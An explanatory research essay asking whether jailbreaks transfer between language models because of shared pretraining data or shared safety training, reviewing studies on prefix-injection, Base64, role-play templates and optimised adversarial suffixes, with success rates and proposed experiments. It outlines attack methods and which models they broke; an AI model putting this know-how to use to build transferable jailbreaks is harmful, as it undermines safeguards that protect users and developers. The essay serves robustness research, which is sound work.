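# Does a jailbreak transfer because models share pretraining data or because they share safety training?

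## Two explanations for why a jailbreak transfers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak found on one model often works on another, sometimes one from a different company. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker can use it to develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and then send it to a commercial model that outsiders can only query.

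Researchers still disagree about why jailbreaks transfer. One explanation is that the models learned from much the same web text. Another is that their developers used similar data and methods to teach them to refuse. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, wrote that the field had no principled way to predict when a jailbreak would transfer. The later conference version of their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, still reports no consensus on the cause. If the cause is similar refusal data, a developer can avoid jailbreaks that work on other models by training on different refusals, but if it is shared web text, every developer who trains on that text has the same problem.

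### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, mostly from the web. The pretraining data recipe is this corpus together with its sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing proportions. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions.

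Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form. The model can learn to refuse harmful requests in either step, because some of the example answers are refusals and in some of the pairs the refusal is the preferred answer. This part of post-training is called safety fine-tuning, and its prompts, refusals and preference pairs are called the safety data.

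Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. Two kinds of modification are common in experiments on transfer. An attack template is fixed text, usually written by hand, that an attacker wraps around many different requests. For example, it might tell the model to play a character who has no rules. An optimised suffix is a string that a search algorithm finds on one model and the attacker appends to a request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known search method and reported that its suffixes also worked on models not used in the search. The source is the model on which the attacker found the jailbreak, and the target is the model on which it is later tried.

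### What each explanation predicts

The shared-text explanation has a precedent in image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traced this to patterns in the training images that help predict the label but that a tiny alteration can destroy. Because the patterns are in the data, classifiers trained on independent samples of similar images tend to learn the same ones, so a picture altered to fool one classifier tends to fool others. Similarly, the explanation holds that language models trained on similar web text form similar associations, and that a jailbreak which exploits an association works on any model that has it. If so, two models with the same corpus should share jailbreaks even if their developers used quite different refusal data, and two models with different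 corpora should share few.

Safety data covers only some of the ways a person can ask for something harmful. According to the shared-safety-training explanation, two models trained on the same prompts and refusals have the same gaps, so a jailbreak that works on one also works on the other. If so, transfer should depend on whether the models share refusal data, regardless of whether they share pretraining data.

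Both explanations are easy to believe, partly because known jailbreaks seem to exploit both pretraining and safety training at once. Wei and colleagues proposed two ways safety training fails, which show how closely the two stages are connected.

Wei and colleagues call one weakness competing objectives, because training a model to be fluent and helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. In their simplest example, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful opening such as "Absolutely! Here's". The model complies because post-training penalises refusing a harmless instruction. Pretraining then makes a refusal very unlikely, since text that starts that way seldom turns into one. On 32 harmful prompts, this attack got a forbidden answer from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, 22% of the time. When the required opening was changed to "Hello!", the figure fell to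 6%, so the wording mattered. If two models share this weakness, they may have learned the same pattern about cheerful openings from the web. Or both developers may have trained hard against needless refusals without including examples of an answer that begins agreeably and then stops.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its refusals don't cover. The standard example is Base64, which encodes ordinary text as strings of letters and digits. A harmful request written in Base64, with the answer requested in Base64 too, succeeded on 34% of prompts with GPT-4 and 38% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. With the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 3%, and the outcome was unclear on 91%, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the model's inability to read such input. The attack therefore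 needs both a base model that has learned to read Base64 and safety training data that leaves it out.

Different safety training may explain why a role-play template called AIM worked on 75% of the prompts with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and they found that Claude refused even a harmless control request inside such a template. This explanation is uncertain because the two models came from different companies that published neither their corpora nor their refusal data, and Wei and colleagues say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

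Their two failure modes remain the usual starting point. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to refine them, and describes the reasons safeguards fail as still insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation with combinations of attacks. The failure modes explain why a single model breaks, and asking which training stage caused that model's Base64 gap makes little sense, because the gap needs both pretraining and safety training. The transfer question, which asks which stage makes two models alike, is easier to answer because an experimenter can change one stage and leave the other alone.

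### Why released chat models cannot decide the matter

Measuring transfer between every pair of released chat models would show whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that have more in common. But it would be hard to tell which similarity is responsible, because models with similar pretraining data tend to have similar safety training too.

Under either explanation, we would expect a jailbreak to transfer easily between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. According to Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), engineers made the 1B and 3B models (one and three billion parameters) by pruning the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the network and keeping the rest. They then trained the pruned models to match the token-by-token predictions of the 8B and 70B models, and post-trained them with a recipe similar to that of Llama 3.1.

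Alibaba's Qwen3 models overlap in another way. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training the smaller models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of the larger ones. The smaller models can therefore pick up what the larger ones learned about refusing.

Comparing models from different companies rules out shared weights as the cause of transfer, but the models' training data is often undisclosed. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, notes that none of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had released its post-training data as of November 2024. A researcher who finds strong transfer between two such models can't check how much refusal data they share, and usually can't check their pretraining data either.

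Research on other kinds of shared error has also had trouble separating the possible causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It lists overlapping web data, convergent preference training and similar architecture as possible reasons but cannot determine which are responsible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) got somewhat further by using regression. On one leaderboard dataset, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a provider or architecture, and also between more accurate models, even when they shared neither. Regression can adjust for provider, but models from the same provider share a corpus, a set of refusals and often a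 common ancestor, so the adjustment does not separate the effects of each.

*JailBound* (2026) measured how well jailbreaks transfer from one Qwen model to a range of released models and concluded that the results do not establish a causal role for family similarity or for shared refusal weaknesses. The same conclusion applies to any comparison of this type, even with a much larger sample, because testing more pairs of released models makes the estimate of transfer more precise without separating its causes.

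### Two more candidates

Models in the same family can also resemble each other because they share a pretraining run, a cause that neither explanation mentions. A pretraining run is one complete training of a model on a data recipe. Two runs on exactly the same data produce base models with different weights, because the starting parameters are random, the order of the text usually changes, and small numerical differences on the hardware build up. Two chat models made from the same base model therefore share the chance features of its run as well as the corpus, while chat models from separate runs on that corpus share only the corpus.

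Sharing pretraining data is different from sharing a pretrained model, though most discussions of "pretraining" as a cause treat them as the same. The difference is large. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models from separate runs on the same data, given the same safety training, break on noticeably different prompts. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) drew a similar distinction in a study of whether decision-making systems that share components reject the same people. It tested shared training data separately from shared models. Sharing data reliably made the outcomes more alike, while the results for sharing a model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it.

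The remaining explanation is that some prompts are easy or hard for every model to refuse. Nearly all chat models refuse a blunt request for something dangerous and comply with the strongest jailbreak templates. Chang and colleagues point out that this alone makes any two models agree to some degree, however they were trained. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that something shared in their training caused it. Better evidence is how much more one kind of pair agrees than another.

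### How often a model breaks, and which prompts break it

To compare two models, researchers can send each one the same set of harmful prompts, several times each, and record the share of responses to each prompt that are not refusals. The list of these shares is the model's vulnerability profile. It shows which prompts break the model, while the average of the shares shows only how often it breaks.

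How often two models break doesn't determine whether they break on the same prompts. Suppose three models are tested on four prompts. The first has non-refusal rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The second has rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so it breaks half as often as the first on every prompt that breaks either model, and the correlation between their profiles is 1. The third has rates of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. It has the same average rate as the first, 0.4, but the correlation between their profiles is −1.

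A plain transfer rate, the share of jailbreaks from the source that also work on the target, counts the two outcomes together. A target that answers almost anything will show a high transfer rate from every source. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) says a prompt transfers if it was optimised for one model and can also induce harmful behaviour in others. Its example is a prompt built against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model that also worked on OPT-125m. OPT-125m is a tiny base model that was never trained to refuse, so the example meets the definition but isn't evidence that the two models share a weakness.

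Corpus and safety data need not matter equally for a model's average non-refusal rate and for which prompts are most likely to jailbreak it. A corpus full of toxic text could raise the non-refusal rate for all prompts without changing their ranking. An experiment that reports only average rates would then show a strong effect of the corpus, but not whether two models share jailbreaks.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

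The cleanest design varies the pretraining data and the safety data independently. Researchers would pretrain several base models on each of two corpora, A and B, then fine-tune some on safety dataset X and others on safety dataset Y, so that all four combinations exist and no two chat models come from the same pretraining run. They would then correlate the vulnerability profiles of every pair of chat models. The figures below are invented to show how to read the result.

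| Pair of models | What the pair shares | Correlation if the causes add up | Correlation if they interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with X, B with Y | Neither corpus nor safety data | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A with X, A with Y | Corpus | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A with X, B with X | Safety data | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A with X, A with X (second run) | Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the additive case, pairs of models that share neither a corpus nor safety data still correlate at 0.60, because some prompts are easy or hard for every model. Sharing the corpus raises the correlation by 0.20 whether or not the pair also shares safety data (from 0.60 to 0.80 without it, and from 0.70 to 0.90 with it). Sharing safety data raises it by 0.10 whether or not the pair shares a corpus. Each factor therefore makes a separate contribution, and both explanations are partly right.

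In the interacting case, sharing only the corpus or only the safety data adds nothing, but sharing both adds 0.30. Splitting that 0.30 between them would be a mistake, because whichever is added first appears to contribute nothing and whichever is added second appears to contribute all of it. The Base64 attack gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the weakness exists only when a model can read Base64 and its safety training didn't cover it.

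Experimenters will be most tempted to drop the requirement of separate pretraining runs. Suppose they train only one base model on corpus A and fine-tune it once on X and once on Y. The two resulting models share a run as well as a corpus, and their correlation might be 0.95 instead of 0.80 (again an invented figure). The experimenters would then attribute 0.35 to the corpus, although 0.15 of that comes from the shared run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a two-by-two design with one base model per corpus to study cognitive biases, and called it cross-tuning. The paper sets out rival predictions much like the ones above, including a mixed outcome if the causes interact. Such a design can identify the influence of the base model as a whole, but can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the run.

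Experimenters take the shortcut mainly because pretraining is expensive. Itzhak and colleagues dismissed pretraining the same model on different corpora as "costly and unrealistic", and Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each of ten pretraining runs at 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Experimenters therefore work with small models, use base models that others have trained, or vary one stage and leave the other fixed.

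Even the full design has a limit that more compute would not remove. Corpora A and B are both likely to consist largely of web pages, so a pair of models that supposedly shares nothing still shares a lot of ordinary internet text, which may account for part of the 0.60. Swapping one web corpus for another tests whether the choice of corpus matters, but not whether web text itself makes models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Testing that would require a corpus with almost no web text, and a model pretrained on it might follow instructions too poorly for a jailbreak to mean much.

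## Attacks built on models trained on ChatGPT's answers

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known way of finding optimised suffixes. They searched for suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial models that they could only query. The suffixes worked much more often on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's newest one. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might be because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

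A model that imitates ChatGPT's answers also imitates its refusals. If this imitation explains why attacks transfer, that would support the shared safety training explanation. But the 2023 experiment could not test this guess, and a later experiment that came close to testing it provides little support.

### Transfer rates in 2023

Zou and colleagues ran the search twice on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna together, then a third time after adding two models from Guanaco, another open family. They then tried the suffixes on 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search. The table gives the percentage of those requests that each commercial model answered.

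| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one suffix works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the bottom row, a request counts as answered if any of the three suffixes, or a longer one made by joining them, worked. The paper's text gives slightly different totals, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The PaLM-2 column also uses a looser test for success than the others. PaLM-2's answers varied, so the researchers sampled eight per request and counted a success if any of them complied, but gave each GPT or Claude model only one try at each prompt.

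All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers showed their results to the companies before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working, so the rates don't indicate how vulnerable current models are.

### The guess about Vicuna

Vicuna's developers made it by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues therefore called it "in some sense" a distilled version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They pointed to research on image classifiers, where attacks transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. GPT-4 and Claude 2 had resisted the suffixes better than the older GPT-3.5. This might mean that newer models were becoming more robust, but Zou and colleagues cautioned that it might also be because the attack was built using a model trained on GPT-3.5's answers. They proposed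 testing this by making similar distilled copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks built on the copies worked better against the originals.

Their own figures fit the guess only loosely. The row for Vicuna alone is the fairest test, since it involves no other source model. In that row, GPT-3.5 answered 34.3% of requests. PaLM-2, whose answers Vicuna was not trained to copy, answered 31.7%, although extra tries inflated its figure. GPT-4 answered about as many requests as GPT-3.5, but it had also answered more of them without the suffix. The suffix therefore added 32.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 on GPT-4, a small advantage for the model Vicuna had copied. GPT-3.5 has a large lead only in the rows that also use Guanaco.

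The attack's success rate on Claude 1 depended heavily on the suffix. It rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when the researchers added Guanaco to the search. The result with Vicuna alone would have suggested that Claude 1 was nearly immune. Guanaco may share something with Claude that Vicuna lacks, or the third search may have happened to find a better suffix. One or two suffixes per set of source models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

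Even a clear difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could have other causes. Anthropic may have trained Claude 2 to resist more attacks of every kind. Claude 2's chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before the model saw them, although the researchers noted that the programming interface had no such filter. LLaMA learned mostly from web text, as the GPT models almost certainly did, so Vicuna probably shares a good deal of pretraining data with ChatGPT, in addition to being trained on its answers.

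Zou and colleagues raised this last possibility. Their suffixes had some success on Claude and on Google's chatbot Bard, which were probably built quite differently from Vicuna. They took this as a sign that some transfer may be normal between any language models "trained on any similar sources". Their discussion therefore includes an early form of both explanations, but no experiment that separates them.

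### A better comparison of source models

To test the guess, researchers could fine-tune several copies of one base model, each on a different company's answers to the same prompts. They would find many suffixes on each copy and try each suffix on every company's model. The copies come from the same pretraining run, so pretraining can't explain a difference between them. Comparing the copies on the same target also removes the effect of how robust that target is overall. The success rates below are invented.

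| Source of the suffixes | Success on ChatGPT | Success on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Base model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers | 60% | 10% |
| Same base model fine-tuned on Claude's answers | 45% | 25% |

Suffixes from both sources work better on ChatGPT, because in this example ChatGPT is easier to break. But on each target, suffixes from that target's imitator beat the other set by 15 points, which is the pattern imitation would produce. If both rows were 60% and 10%, imitation would explain none of the gap between the two targets. A researcher who had only the first row couldn't tell these cases apart, and the 2023 comparison came close to having only that row.

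To test the role of pretraining data, researchers would need another comparison that keeps the copied answers fixed and replaces the base model with several trained on a different corpus. An imitator also copies a company's ordinary helpful answers along with its refusals, so finding that imitation helps an attack would not show that the copied refusals were responsible. Controlled distillation on harmless answers alone can address that.

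*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* includes part of this design. One of its sources was a set of LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and the suffix from that source had the highest average success across the commercial targets. This average can't test the imitation idea, because imitating Claude should help mainly against Claude, and the average combines results from several companies' models. Some sources may simply produce suffixes that work better against every target. In the same paper, transfer rose during the first half of the search and then declined as the suffix became too specialised to its sources, so the ranking of sources could depend partly on when each search stopped.

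### Thirteen open models

Commercial models are harder to study because outsiders can't see their filters or know when a company has patched a published attack. For that reason, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) concentrated on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Six had gone through preference optimisation for safety: Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B, and two versions of Starling 7B. The seven without it were Vicuna 7B and 13B, Guanaco 7B and 13B, Koala 7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5-7B.

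The researchers measured how many percentage points a suffix added to the share of harmful answers, so that a model that answered many requests without a suffix would not look especially vulnerable to the attack. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The 2023 experiment had relied largely on checking for stock refusal phrases, which can count an evasive or useless answer as a success. The researchers ran three separate searches for each set of source models.

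Suffixes from two of the 2023 paper's three sets of source models showed some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat, and the suffixes from Vicuna alone also had some effect on Guanaco 7B. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and the later Starling model. Using the older scoring method, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Searching on the preference-optimised models themselves didn't help. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa, although Meta released the two together and they presumably had almost the same pretraining corpus and safety data. These failures would count against both explanations if the suffixes had worked well on the models they came from. But suffixes found on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three suffixes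 optimised on both models at once drew no harmful answers from either.

Luck also had a large effect on the results of the repeat searches. In 2023, a suffix optimised on Llama 2 7B Chat worked on 84% of new requests. When Meade and colleagues repeated this with the same scoring method, the best of their three suffixes reached 59.7%, and the average was 38%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Differences this large between suffixes from one source could easily be mistaken for differences between sources, which is a reason to be careful with every row of the 2023 table.

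### An imitator that could not break its teacher

The gap between preference-optimised models and the rest led Meade and colleagues to look more closely at models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone. Two of these, Vicuna and Koala, were trained to imitate larger models. The researchers trained a third imitator, DistilLlama2-7B, by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B base model on Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to prompts from a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. They also fine-tuned that base model on two other datasets, Saferpaca and SelfAlign. Saferpaca contains 20,000 general instructions and 2,000 safety examples. SelfAlign consists of examples that a base model generated from a small set of human-written guidelines.

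The table shows how often these models gave harmful answers to plain requests, averaged over five sets of test questions.

| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful answers without a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Imitation of Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Examples generated from guidelines | 4.8% |
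| Vicuna-7B | Imitation of ChatGPT | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | Imitation of larger models | 20.4% |

DistilLlama2 refused plain requests almost exactly as its teacher did, but it was much weaker against suffix attacks. Searches on DistilLlama2, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna found working suffixes within the first few steps, whereas searches on Llama 2 7B Chat were slow and often had little success.

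Meade and colleagues then tried suffixes from 21 sets of source models on each of these targets. Even with the most successful source for each target, almost no suffixes transferred to Llama 2 7B Chat, while many transferred to Koala and Saferpaca. One of the 21 sources, DistilLlama2, had the same base model as Llama 2 7B Chat and was trained on its answers, yet suffixes from DistilLlama2 barely worked on Llama 2 7B Chat.

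This is close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed, which was to distil a robust model and attack the original through the copy. The negative result shows that imitation is not enough to make an attack transfer, even when the imitator and its teacher share a pretraining run. It doesn't rule out that imitation helps, because Llama 2 7B Chat resisted nearly everything, including many suffixes optimised directly on it, which left little room for an advantage to appear. Imitation might have mattered more in attacks on GPT-3.5, which was a much easier target.

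### Why the safety method is not the safety data

The results show that post-training strongly affects how often attacks on a model succeed. Llama 2 7B Chat was much more robust than DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign, even though all four come from the same base model and the researchers gave them the same system message and chat format. Pretraining therefore can't explain the difference.

These results are less informative about which part of post-training was responsible. Meade and colleagues emphasise the difference between preference optimisation and fine-tuning on examples, but Meta's post-training of Llama 2 Chat probably also involved far more safety data than the 2,000 examples in Saferpaca. The training method changed along with the amount and content of the data. OpenChat is also hard to explain by preference optimisation, because suffixes from the 2023 source models failed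 on it even though it had no preference optimisation for safety.

The results also don't show that models share jailbreaks because they share safety data. Showing that would require comparing two sources whose training differs only in whether they share the target's safety data. The experiment mostly varied the target's robustness. A suffix from almost any source will tend to do badly on Llama 2 Chat and better on Koala, whichever model's refusals the source learned. If a target answers at most 3% of requests under any suffix, a source that shares its safety data can beat one that doesn't by at most 3 percentage points.

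Gemma, Llama 2 Chat and Starling, the robust models, were all trained with preference optimisation, but suffixes found on one family did not transfer consistently to the others either. This fits the shared-safety-training explanation if transfer depends on the content of the refusals rather than the training method, but the same result would be expected if all three families were hard to attack.

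### What a successful suffix changes inside the model

We can learn little from success rates about what a suffix does once the model reads it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The activations at one layer form a vector, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions.

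Their analysis relies on a refusal direction, which is a model's average activations on harmful prompts minus its average activations on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this vector to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

Call the refusal direction *r*, the activations for a harmful request *a*, and the activations for the same request with a suffix *b*. Ball and colleagues calculated three quantities:

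- Refusal connectivity is *a · r*, the dot product of the two vectors. It measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push is *a · r − b · r*, the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of *b − a* that lies at right angles to *r*. It measures how far the suffix moves the activations in ways that have nothing to do with the refusal direction.

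In an invented two-dimensional example, let *r* be (1, 0), *a* be (8, 1) and *b* be (3, 5). The refusal connectivity is 8. The suffix lowers the first coordinate from 8 to 3, so the push is 5, and raises the second from 1 to 5, so the orthogonal shift is 4.

The researchers made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B Chat). Requests that activated the refusal direction less strongly were easier to jailbreak. The suffixes that transferred were mainly those that pushed strongly away from refusal. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and its importance varied between models. On every model, similarity of meaning between two requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

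Most of this evidence concerns transfer from one request to another within a single model, so it can help explain what makes a suffix effective, but it can't show which training stage makes two models alike. Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Those from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. An earlier version of the paper found that the predictors behaved on suffixes going from Llama 3.2 to Qwen much as they did within Qwen. There were too few successes in the other direction to find any significant effect.

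If shared pretraining text or safety data alone determined transfer, attacks should transfer about equally well from Llama 3.2 to Qwen and from Qwen to Llama 3.2, because the overlap is the same in both directions. The lopsided result must therefore have another cause. The obvious candidates are that Llama 3.2 is harder to break and that a suffix strong enough to break it is also strong enough to break Qwen.

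The three predictors don't show where the weakness comes from, because Ball and colleagues measured them in finished chat models, after both pretraining and safety training. If one suffix pushes two models away from refusal, both may have learned from web text to represent harmful requests in similar ways, or their developers may have used similar examples to teach them when to refuse. The push would look the same in either case. Comparing base models with the chat models made from them can help show where the refusal direction comes from. A more direct test would be to measure the push of the same suffixes in models whose pretraining corpus and safety data were varied independently.

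### Results on newer models

Suffixes still transfer between some newer models. *SALSA* (2026) reports 100% success on three newer open models, two of them from families not used to build the attack, but notes that success rates this high limit what can be concluded. If every attack on a target succeeds, we can't tell whether suffixes built on related models transfer better than those built on unrelated ones.

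Jailbreaks transfer less consistently from large models to small ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* collected 30,000 jailbreak prompts made for Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Phi-3 medium, using optimised suffixes and two other kinds of automated attack. The researchers tried these prompts on six models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. Some prompts never produced an unsafe answer from a given small model and others did so in a fraction of the samples, whereas harmless prompts almost never did. Transfer was strongest to two of the smallest models, including the base model OPT-125m. The researchers wanted to use small models to detect attacks on larger ones, which requires only occasional transfer, and they didn't try to separate the effects of shared pretraining data and shared safety training.

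*Snare* (2026) compared models that differed much less. It proposes a defence that adds a small set of trained weights to an existing model, and it tested whether suffixes transfer between the original and defended versions of models in three families. Hardly any transferred in either direction, so a modest amount of further training can stop transfer even between two versions of the same model with the same architecture. However, the defence was designed specifically to disrupt the search for suffixes, and a failed search on the defended model may yield strings that don't work on any model. Ordinary differences between two companies' refusal data might have a much smaller effect on transfer.

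*Snare* also found that some source models are better than others for attacking unrelated models, and Llama 3 8B was the best of those it compared. The possibility of such a difference complicated the 2023 result for LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs.

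## Twenty open models, and what copying harmless answers does to transfer

Each of the suffix experiments relied on a few searches, and luck in those searches made it harder to compare source models. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by trying one fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open chat models. They then fine-tuned some of the models on other models' answers to harmless instructions and found that jailbreaks transferred better afterwards.

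They concluded that jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways internally, and not merely because safety training fails to cover unusual prompts. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, makes the stronger claim that transfer is a result of similar representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". Similar representations could come from shared pretraining text, but post-training also affects how a model represents text, so the experiments need a closer look before they count as evidence for either explanation.

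### Scoring a jailbreak on one model

Seven of the 20 models are Llamas (versions 3 to 3.3), seven are Google's Gemma models and six are Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The jailbreaks come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that applies 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts. The strategies include role-play templates such as AIM, encodings such as Base64, persuasive rewordings, and suffixes from earlier research.

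Each model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million responses in total. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each response from 0 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 1 (a fully helpful answer to the harmful request). Angell and colleagues define jailbreak strength as the mean of the ten scores and jailbreak success as the highest. A prompt that draws eight refusals and two answers scored 0.9 therefore has a strength of 0.18 and a success of 0.9.

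A single response would have been a poor guide, because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five. But taking the highest score makes success easy to reach, since a prompt that works only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. So two models can both count as broken by a prompt that one almost always answers and the other almost always refuses.

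### Measuring whether two models group prompts alike

The researchers compared the models' internal representations using only harmless prompts, 10,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt, they recorded every model's activations at the last token, about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. Each prompt is then a point in a model's activation space, and the researchers found its 100 nearest neighbours among the other prompts. Two models are similar if each prompt has the same neighbours in both.

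An invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each shows the calculation.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Poem about snow | Poem about snow |
| Poem about snow | Poem about rain | Soup recipe |

Each row gives one link per model, from a prompt to its neighbour. Together the two models have five distinct links, and they share three of them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In general, similarity is the number of links that both models have divided by the number that at least one of them has. With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours each, two models that picked neighbours at random would score about 0.005. A score of 0.5 means that two models agree on about two-thirds of the neighbours, and Angell and colleagues rarely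 saw a higher one.

The measure never compares one model's activation vectors with another's, so it works even when the vectors have different numbers of dimensions. For the same reason, rotating all of a model's points together or scaling them up doesn't change it.

The researchers picked the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because similarity there predicted transfer best. This choice probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer they had picked in advance.

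### Similar models share jailbreaks

For each source and target, Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts whether it jailbreaks the target, counting a success score of 0.5 or more as a jailbreak. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random prompt that jailbreaks the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that doesn't. A value of 0.5 means strength on the source predicts no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks the prompts perfectly. Because the AUROC compares prompts on the same target, a target that answers almost everything doesn't automatically score well, as it would with a plain transfer rate. The researchers averaged the results for the two directions of each pair.

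No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. One likely reason is that some of the 33 strategies work better than others on almost any model, so one model's ranking of the prompts suits most targets.

The trend was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Six models make 15 distinct pairs, and each model appears in five of them, so a few unusual models could produce much of the pattern.

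The full comparison has 190 distinct pairs (the paper counts each direction separately and reports 380). By a simple count, 57 of them pair two models from the same family. These models are the most likely to be similar, but they also tend to share both pretraining data and post-training, and sometimes a pretraining run, so comparing them can't show whether jailbreaks transfer because of shared pretraining data or shared safety training.

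Ability may also be partly responsible. A model that can't read Base64 can't answer a request written in it, so capable models share some jailbreaks that don't work on weaker ones. Angell and colleagues took their similarity measure from research on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained in different ways converge on similar representations. If this convergence increases with ability, capable models would have more similar representations and share more encoded jailbreaks, even if neither caused the other.

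The researchers sensibly chose harmless prompts so that the measure would not depend on mechanisms that only sensitive requests trigger. But similarity on these prompts could still reflect post-training as well as pretraining. All 20 models are chat models, and the activations come from just before the model begins its answer. Post-training also teaches a model how to answer harmless instructions, so it can change which of them the model represents similarly.

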